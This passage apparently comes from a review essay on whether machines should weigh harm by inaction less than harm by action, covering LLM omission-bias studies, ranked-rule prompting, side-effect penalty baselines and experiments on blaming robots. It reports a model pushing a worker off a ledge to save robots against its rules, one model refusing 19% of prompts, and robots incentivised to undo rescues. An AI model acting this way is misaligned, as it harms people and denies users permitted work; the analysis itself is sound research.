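Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several of these effects using twenty dilemmas and ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing the conduct, which answer came first and what the answers were called. The largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the wording and order of the answers. Several of the newest models seemed unbiased when Huang merely reversed the question, but they favoured one kind of verdict, a bias that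 swapping the answers' wording and order could not reveal.

Unlike OMIT's dilemmas, Huang's did not reverse the default, so the results don't show how much of the bias in OMIT is a preference for the word "no". One could find out by adding questions in which "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" Another method is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model record the decision. When Huang did this, two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and the results matched a separate graded measure fairly well.

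### What the formal models would answer

The programs from machine ethics would also give different results on the paired-frame test. A program that always chooses the outcome with the greatest utility would be consistent in every pair, apart from ties. The do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues always permits doing nothing. If the deer's death and its continued suffering both count as harms, the principle forbids killing the deer in the action frame and stopping the friend in the omission frame. A program following it would answer no both times, as it would in any pair where each outcome includes a harm that the other avoids.

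The harm penalty of Richens and colleagues gives results between these extremes. Suppose that outcome A is better for Ann by an amount a, outcome B is better for Ben by an amount b, and we add up utility and harm over both people. If doing nothing is the default action and leads to B, acting increases Ann's utility by a and harms Ben by b. With an aversion to harm of λ, the agent acts only if

a > (1 + λ)b.

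In the other frame, doing nothing leads to A, and the agent acts only if

b > (1 + λ)a.

The agent therefore answers no to both frames whenever neither stake is more than 1 + λ times the other. With λ at 1, this means neither person has more than twice as much at stake as the other. Such an agent shows omission bias only when the stakes are close. This would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that the bias grew as their five philosophical roles disagreed more, though the models may also say no simply because they are uncertain. The formula cannot produce a yes to both frames, so it cannot explain the behaviour of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

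There may also be good reasons for a double no that have nothing to do with the default. Stopping a friend who has decided to act means interfering with them, while leaving a friend to wait does not. In another OMIT pair, the agent owes a relative money and has either not started to repay it or already scheduled the transfer. Scheduling the transfer may have led the relative to expect the money. Lee and colleagues excluded cases in which the other person was the agent's superior, because obedience might explain a model's no, but they could not remove every difference of this kind. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that even deciding which biases to remove from a model is an ethical choice.

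### Ranked rules in the prompt

Designers who don't trust what a model has learned can give it written rules. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten small and medium-sized models follow such rules. They wrote 90 dilemmas about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals, robots and personal conflicts, and four ranked lists of rules. Under the Utility list, the model must minimise harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. The Dual-Process list ranks avoiding direct physical harm above minimising total harm. The other two lists also cover harm to the agent itself.

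To score the answers, the researchers measure how far a model's choices satisfy each rule, from 0 to 1, and take a weighted average. If there are k rules, the lowest has the weight wₖ = 1, and the weight of each higher rule is

wᵢ₋₁ = (wᵢ + … + wₖ + 1)/β,

where β sets how finely the score separates the ranks. With β at 1, three rules have weights of 4, 2 and 1, so satisfying the top rule counts for more than satisfying both of the others.

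In the footbridge case, two of the Dual-Process rules apply: do not directly harm a human (weight 2), and minimise the number of humans harmed (weight 1). If we assume that pushing the man fully satisfies the second rule and leaving him does not satisfy it at all, a model that never pushes scores 2/3 and one that always pushes scores 1/3. Under the Utility list, only the rule about numbers applies, so pushing scores 1 and leaving him scores 0. Only the first Dual-Process rule encodes the moral difference between killing the man and letting the five die, and anyone can read or delete that rule.

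If a model refuses to answer, CORDA records the outcome that would have followed from doing nothing, so a refusal at the footbridge counts as letting five people die. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, however, when ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet replied that they had no moral preferences, as they sometimes did, the researchers asked again until the models chose. Asking again is better for comparing models with people, but CORDA's method is closer to what happens when a machine has to act and there is no time for another prompt.

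Without a list, nine of the ten models gave answers that fitted Dual-Process best. When Singh and colleagues gave them the Utility list, their answers depended heavily on how the one person would die. All ten models threw the switch in over 90% of runs. At the footbridge, nine of the ten left the man alone in more than half of the runs, although the list told them to push. The models followed the list even less when it required throwing someone out of a lifeboat or killing a healthy patient for his organs.

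In these results, the models seem to respond to physical contact, to harm as a means, or to both, much as people do in the experiments by Cushman and colleagues. The four stories vary these features together, so comparing them cannot separate the features' effects. The results don't indicate a general preference for inaction, because throwing the switch is an act that kills somebody. The models may also have learned the usual answer to the switch case from the many discussions of it in their training data.

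The researchers sorted every combination of dilemma and list by whether the model chose the best action according to the list. Across the ten models,

- 24% to 28% of choices were right both with and without the list,
- 47% to 60% were right only with the list, and
- 14% to 27% were wrong both times.

This classification has no group for choices that were right without the list and wrong with it. The weighted scores also rose by only 0.013 to 0.050 on average when the models saw a list, which seems a small gain if the list corrected about half the choices. Many of the choices it corrected may have been only slightly worse than the best one.

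Nine of the models refused under 2.6% of prompts. The tenth, gpt-oss-20b, refused 19% of all prompts and 28.9% of the medical ones. Some of the other failures were harmful acts. In one dilemma, Command-R 7B had to choose between a maintenance worker and four prototype robots in a fire. The list put human harm first, but the model chose to push the worker off a ledge to save the robots, on the grounds that they could rescue people in future.

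Singh and colleagues attribute the models' resistance to the Utility list to safety training, but they didn't compare models before and after such training. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of Llama versions is better evidence that training matters, though it concerns omission bias rather than obedience to rules. Larger models may also follow ranked rules more reliably. A model that refuses to kill a patient for his organs, regardless of its prompt, may be doing what its developer wants.

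### What developers write down

Developers also write principles for their own models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself. It distinguishes this from intervening to prevent harms that nobody has asked Claude to address, which it thinks Claude's role should limit. It also generally treats harm that Claude does directly as worse than harm that someone else chooses to do with Claude's help. The event-calculus program of Berreby and colleagues separates causing from enabling in a similar way.

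The constitution also contains a few hard constraints that no user can override, and these restrict only Claude's own actions. For example, Claude must never help to make a biological weapon, but it has no absolute duty to stop others from making one. Claude can therefore always satisfy all the hard constraints at once by refusing, though Anthropic adds that refusing isn't automatically safe in other respects and that being unhelpful has drawbacks. In this way the constraints work like the do-no-harm principle. If Anthropic had also made preventing such weapons a hard constraint, Claude could face the problem of the Asimovian principle, where every option breaks a rule.

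The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by authority. The rules at the top are mostly prohibitions, and if two of them conflict, the model should default to inaction.

Neither company derives its rule from a theory of causation. Both distinguish what the model does from what it fails to prevent, and both rely partly on the model's judgment to apply that distinction. Critics can read and dispute these principles, as they can the Andersons' rule, but they have to test the model to find out how closely it follows them.

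### Leaving the verdict to a solver

A language model could also translate the story into a causal model or a logic program, and a solver could then work out the verdict. The solver would always give the same verdict for the same program, and a person could check the equations and defaults before anyone relied on them. Singh and colleagues report that the models in CORDA followed flat prohibitions more reliably than they minimised harm. A solver with the right utilities could compare the options by adding those utilities up.

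The weak point is translating a case into formal terms. On one reading of Kant's rule, HERA's verdict on Bob, who lets Alice drown, depends on which of two equally reasonable equations the programmer writes, and a language model could write either. Small errors also add up. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord needed 39 formulas to describe the switch case. If a language model got each formula right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 39 right only about 68% of the time.

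The solver could catch some of these errors, such as contradictions or events with no cause, but it cannot catch a wrong default. If the language model treats rescuing as normal for a doctor but not for a bystander, it is using what it has learned about duties, and any bias in that learning will affect the verdict. The designer can at least see which default the model chose by reading a line of code, which a yes-or-no answer would not show.

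Paired frames could also test the translation. The two programs for the deer should contain the same outcomes and utilities and differ only in what happens if the driver does nothing. If a utility also changed between the frames, the default would have affected the language model's description of the harm, and the designer could see where. Someone who knows the duties of the people in the story needs to check the defaults separately, because two programs can contain the same outcomes and still classify the same omission differently.

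## Should a machine treat harm by inaction as less serious?

A designer who has encoded the distinction between doing and allowing harm still has to decide whether the machine should give it any weight. Philosophers have mainly debated the distinction as it applies to people, who have lives of their own and limited time and energy for strangers. Only some of their arguments apply to a care robot or a driverless car.

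### Reasons for the distinction

Woollard defends the doctrine of doing and allowing by arguing that, without it, people would either be permitted to kill for their own projects or be required to make constant sacrifices for strangers. A similar problem arises for a robot, which has no projects of its own but serves an owner who does. Suppose a robot looks after Ruth, who has dementia. If failing to help is as serious as doing harm, the robot has to leave Ruth whenever somebody nearby needs it more, so she no longer really has a robot of her own. Its designers could avoid this by letting it always put Ruth first. But if doing and allowing harm are equivalent, the robot would then also be permitted to injure a neighbour to fetch her medicine on time.

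In *The Indispensability Argument for the Doing/Allowing Asymmetry*, Fischer argues on psychological grounds that people can build stable moral communities only if they care about morality, and that they can care about it only if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Morality uses up self-control, emotion and thought, and serious matters use up the most. In his example, a medical researcher discovers that her new drug causes severe long-term harm the day before production starts. Others would expect her to lose sleep until she had made this public. If every preventable death made the same demand on everyone, people would presumably have little energy left for anything else.

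Fischer limits his argument to "creatures like us", and machines don't worry as we do. The argument therefore gives no direct reason to build a machine that treats harm by inaction as less serious. People who rely on this distinction might find it hard to live alongside machines that ignore it, but that would need a separate argument.

Another argument for treating harm by inaction as less serious is that absolute duties to prevent harm can conflict, while a machine that is free to do nothing can obey any number of prohibitions at once. Claude, for example, can always comply with all of Anthropic's hard constraints by declining to act. If two swimmers are drowning at opposite ends of a beach, a single lifeguard robot with an absolute duty to save each of them will fail in one duty. This is a good reason to make only prohibitions absolute, but not to count a death the machine allows for less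 than one it causes. A robot that weighed both kinds of death equally, but had no absolute duties, could swim to the nearer person without breaking a rule.

A machine can also do great damage by intervening on a mistaken belief. Suppose a security robot tackles anyone it identifies as an attacker. One encounter in 1,000 is a real attack, and the robot detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless encounters. In 100,000 encounters it will flag 99 attackers and 999 innocent people, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. If tackling an innocent person is as bad as letting an attack happen, the robot does about ten times as much harm as it prevents.

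A robot programmed with these figures would not need the doctrine of doing and allowing, because minimising expected harm would keep it from tackling anyone. The doctrine is more useful if the robot overestimates its reliability. Suppose it wrongly estimates that 99% of its alarms are real. To stop it from tackling people, the designers would have to make harm it causes count at least 99 times as much as harm it allows. A flat prohibition would be simpler and safer. The same software may also run on thousands of robots, which would all make the same mistake, and someone who learned what triggers an alarm could stage one.

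Mistaken inaction can also lead to deaths. But when a machine wrongly fails to act, a person may still be able to step in, whereas nobody can undo a fatal intervention. This favours restraint more when someone else is there to help.

### The victim's objection

Maria is driving to the hospital and will die if she is late. In one case, she sees Wilfred lying injured by the road, and he will die unless she stops. In the other, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can reach the hospital in time only by driving over him. It seems that she may drive past him in the first case but must not drive over him in the second. In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, Joe Carlsmith asks why this difference matters enough that Maria must die rather than drive over Wilfred.

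Whether he is killed or left to die doesn't seem to matter to Wilfred. He loses his life and everything he loves either way, and Carlsmith thinks Wilfred has no reason to give up anything to be left to die rather than killed. One might reply that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged, and that only the killing wrongs him. Carlsmith considers this circular, because it assumes the moral difference it was supposed to explain. He also can't find a plausible interest of Maria's that would explain why she must give up her life. Finally, he rejects the view that people simply have a stronger claim against being killed, and that this claim matters even though it reflects nothing anyone has reason to care about. He finds this an alienated picture of morality, although he accepts that an unappealing view may still be true.

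Carlsmith objects only to the view that the distinction matters in itself. He sets aside pragmatic justifications, which appeal to the benefits of a practice, such as making people's conduct easier to predict or dividing up responsibility. The arguments about mistaken beliefs and absolute rules are both pragmatic, so his objection doesn't apply to them. A healthy man walking past a hospital also has a pragmatic reason to care whether the surgical robot inside would kill him for his organs, even if he would be equally dead either way. However, a designer who relies only on such benefits should be willing to relax the rule where they no longer apply, for instance if a machine's alarms become very reliable.

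Colombo's view that "doing" and "allowing" are labels applied by a heuristic, reliable mainly in ordinary cases, gives a further reason for doubt, because machines will often face cases that are unusual for people. Philosophers dispute whether Bennett's benefactor, who cancels a direct debit, does harm or only allows it, and Carlsmith finds a similar case of McMahan's just as unclear. People rarely have to judge such cases, but a program that manages automatic payments cancels transfers routinely. Its designers could hardly rely on intuitions that people formed from cases like pushing someone or leaving a child to drown in a pond.

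### No life to protect

The doctrine of doing and allowing combines a constraint, which forbids Maria to drive over Wilfred, with a permission, which lets her drive past him to save herself. Suppose that Maria's car is instead an empty driverless car with a nearly flat battery, and that stopping for Wilfred would strand it but harm no one else. The permission would then protect only property, and avoiding a scratched or stranded car is a poor reason to let a man die. The constraint still applies when Wilfred is stuck on the bridge, because it protects him.

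A designer could therefore keep the constraint without giving the machine the permission. The car would have to stop for Wilfred even when that is worse for the car, but it could not run over one person to save two others. Carlsmith doubts there is any reason to treat the permission and the constraint as a package. But if the car is carrying Maria, her life is at stake again, and the permission is hers, not the car's. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of Ruth and her robot.

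### Doing nothing at speed

All of this assumes that a machine can do nothing. For a robot standing in a corridor, it is fairly clear what this means. For a car moving at 30 metres a second, "doing nothing" could mean

- leaving the steering and the speed as they are,
- sending no commands to the steering or the motor,
- continuing along the planned route, or
- braking to a stop.

Suppose a car is on a bend with a radius of 500 metres when its steering commands stop. If its wheels straighten, it will be about 3.6 metres off course after two seconds, roughly the width of a lane. If it holds its current steering angle, it will follow the bend but turn off the road when the bend ends.

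Scheutz and Malle describe a car that must strike a pedestrian, endanger its driver or risk killing people by crashing into oncoming traffic. None of these options is harmless, so a set of prohibitions no longer guarantees the car a permitted option.

The choice of default also changes what counts as doing harm. Suppose the car will hit a pedestrian if it drives on, but a lorry will hit it from behind if it brakes. If the default is to drive on, driving on allows the pedestrian's death, and braking does harm to the people in the collision. If the default is to brake for anyone in the road, as most people would expect of a driver, driving on does harm and braking only allows the collision.

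A designer could avoid the default by tracing physical processes, as production theories of causation do. The car's momentum kills the pedestrian, so the car does harm by hitting him, whether or not it sent a command. This matches the judgment that a driver who is too scared to swerve still does harm. But if the only alternative is to swerve into somebody else, the car does harm either way. It is then like the driver in Foot's original trolley case, who has to kill either one person or five, and the distinction between doing and allowing no longer gives a reason to prefer either option.

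### Baselines for side effects

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to stop machines from causing side effects. A robot whose only reward is for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its way. One remedy is to subtract a penalty, so that the robot maximises

reward − β × d(s, b),

where s is the state of the world, b is a baseline state chosen for comparison, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared several baselines, including one from work by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Each can create a bad incentive:

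- **Starting state.** Here b is the world as it was when the robot began. The robot pays for every change, including changes that other people make. If someone is about to eat lunch, the robot has an incentive to take the plate away so that the food stays as it was.
- **Inaction.** Here b is the world as it would be now if the robot had done nothing from the beginning. People can eat in peace, but suppose the robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the intact vase counts as a side effect. Once the robot has its reward, it has an incentive to put the vase back on the belt.
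- **Stepwise inaction.** Here b is the world as it would be if the robot had done nothing at the latest step only. The robot can now leave the rescued vase alone. But suppose it opens the front door to go out on an errand, and the wind will knock over a vase unless somebody shuts the door. The robot pays at most once, for opening the door. After that, doing nothing means that the vase breaks, so the robot has no incentive to shut the door.

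The robot that leaves the door open resembles the woman who poisoned a teapot in the morning and says nothing in the afternoon. At each later step, she only fails to prevent a death. The starting-state baseline has the opposite fault, because it holds the robot responsible for everything it allows to change. A baseline of inaction from the beginning would give the robot a reason to shut the door, but also a reason to undo its own rescues. We want the robot to reverse the effects of leaving the door open and keep the effects of saving the vase, but none of these baselines specifies which effect is bad and which is good.

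The stepwise baseline is even less suitable for a moving car. If doing nothing at the next step would send the car off the road, the baseline outcome b is a crash. A penalty on every difference from b would then penalize the car for staying on the road. If only outcomes worse than b were penalized, the car could scrape a parked car without penalty, because a crash would have done more damage.

### What people expect of robots

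A designer could instead ask people how they want a machine to behave. The psychologist Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues have done this with a story about a coal mine. Four miners are trapped in a runaway train that will crash into a wall and kill them. Either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" can switch the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner.

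Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, ran two online experiments with 316 people in total. People expected a robot more strongly than a repairman to sacrifice one miner by switching the train, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman if it did not. They blamed the repairman more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, which is the usual omission bias. This bias was missing or reversed for the robot. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* says the robot received almost as much blame for refraining as for acting, while Malle and Scheutz later said it received more blame for refraining.

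The pattern depends on how people imagine the robot. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz added pictures to the story and recruited 633 people for the first of three studies. People blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for inaction than for action, but their judgments of a humanoid robot did not differ in this way from their judgments of human agents. The pattern can also disappear when the text draws attention to the victims, for instance by saying that the robot will "direct the train toward the single miner".

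In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) tested whether the pattern was limited to Americans. They ran two experiments, the first with 503 Japanese participants in the analysis, and found that people in both countries blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu had not found this, but its methods differed. In the first experiment, 39 of the 240 people who read about a robot (16%) were unwilling to blame it, objecting, for example, that it was only a robot or that its designers were to blame. The average in three earlier American studies was 32%.

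In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) summarise the group's research, including a later paper in *Cognition* (2025). They report that people tend to hold humans and robots to similar norms when the death is a side effect, as it is in the mine. Blame differs more, because people empathise with a human and so show some leniency that they do not show a robot. They can imagine the repairman freezing when faced with a terrible choice. If this explanation is right, some of the leniency towards human omissions comes from sympathy for the person deciding, and could not be predicted from causal structure or duty.

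Studies using other scenarios give mixed results. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) recounts over 80 randomised experiments, from which researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study of a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but risk a child's life. People held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. This reverses the usual omission bias for humans, perhaps because people expect a pilot to carry out a planned strike. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one driving study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, and another in which they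 blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed one, and that this difference was about the same for humans and machines. That result would fit a model built on duties, but it would not show which duties people think a machine has.

### The robot and its engineers

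Chen and Xie gave the mine story to 1,002 American adults. Some read about the repairman and some about the robot. Others read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and judged either the robot or the engineers.

| Whom people judged | Redirecting is permissible | The train should be redirected |
|---|---|---|
| The repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| The robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
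| The engineers, for how they program it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

In Chen and Xie's study, people found the sacrifice equally permissible for the repairman and the robot. But mentioning the engineers reduced the share who found it permissible for the robot by 9.2 percentage points (p = 0.029). The share who thought engineers should program the robot to redirect the train was also 13.4 points lower than the share who thought the robot should redirect it when no engineers were mentioned (p = 0.001). Most people in every group still favoured redirecting the train. The question asked about directing it "toward the single miner", wording that can remove the difference in blame between humans and robots. This may partly explain the similar results for the repairman and the robot, although the study asked about permissibility, not blame.

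People are more willing to let a robot sacrifice somebody when they are not thinking about who programmed it to do so. This is awkward for a designer, because what the robot does and how it was programmed are the same decision. Chen and Xie suggest that programmers may face stricter standards because they have time to reflect, unlike a repairman who has to decide on the spot.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied software instead of robots. In their basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty people rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the AI higher than the user on both cause (80 against 42, standardised difference 0.78) and blame (78 against 45, standardised difference 0.66).

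In Carro and Lagnado's second study, when the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, people gave the user a blame rating of 87 and the AI a rating of 47. In a third study, they swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the order and a human carried it out. People gave that human a blame rating of about 87, far above the 47 they had given the AI for doing the same thing. The causal chain was the same in both studies, so a model that used only its structure would have to give the human and the AI the same rating. Carro and Lagnado think people see a human as freer to refuse an order.

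Another of their studies comes close to testing omissions. In one version, the AI's developer tests the system, finds that it can attack banks and releases it anyway. In the other, the developer releases the system without testing it. People's ratings of the developer's causal role and blame did not differ significantly between the versions. People may think that a developer has a duty to test, and so treat neglecting the tests as seriously as ignoring the results. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of omission, because the user ordered the hacking only in the first version, and both developers acted by releasing the system. Introducing the developer also lowered people's ratings of the user, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

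### Fitting a model to the wrong agent

Suppose a designer fits a model to people's blame of human agents and installs it in a mechanical-looking repair robot. The model will predict more blame for switching the train than for leaving it alone, because that is how people judge a human repairman. A robot that minimises predicted blame will therefore let the four miners die, but people blame such a robot more for that choice than for switching the train. The opposite error is possible for software that follows a user's orders, because a model fitted to blame of human accomplices would predict far more blame than people assign to the AI.

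A model fitted to judgments of permissibility might do better, since the same share of people judged it permissible for the repairman and for the robot to redirect the train. But the designer would still have to decide whether to ask people about the robot or about the engineers. People asked about the engineers favor more restraint, and it is the engineers who make the choice.

Most of the older experiments on acts and omissions, such as those about tennis players and carts, had human agents. Before applying the results to a machine, a designer would have to repeat the experiments with that machine as the agent, showing people what it looks like and telling them who programmed it. Malle and Scheutz expect people's responses to autonomous robots to change over time, so the designer would also have to repeat the experiments later.
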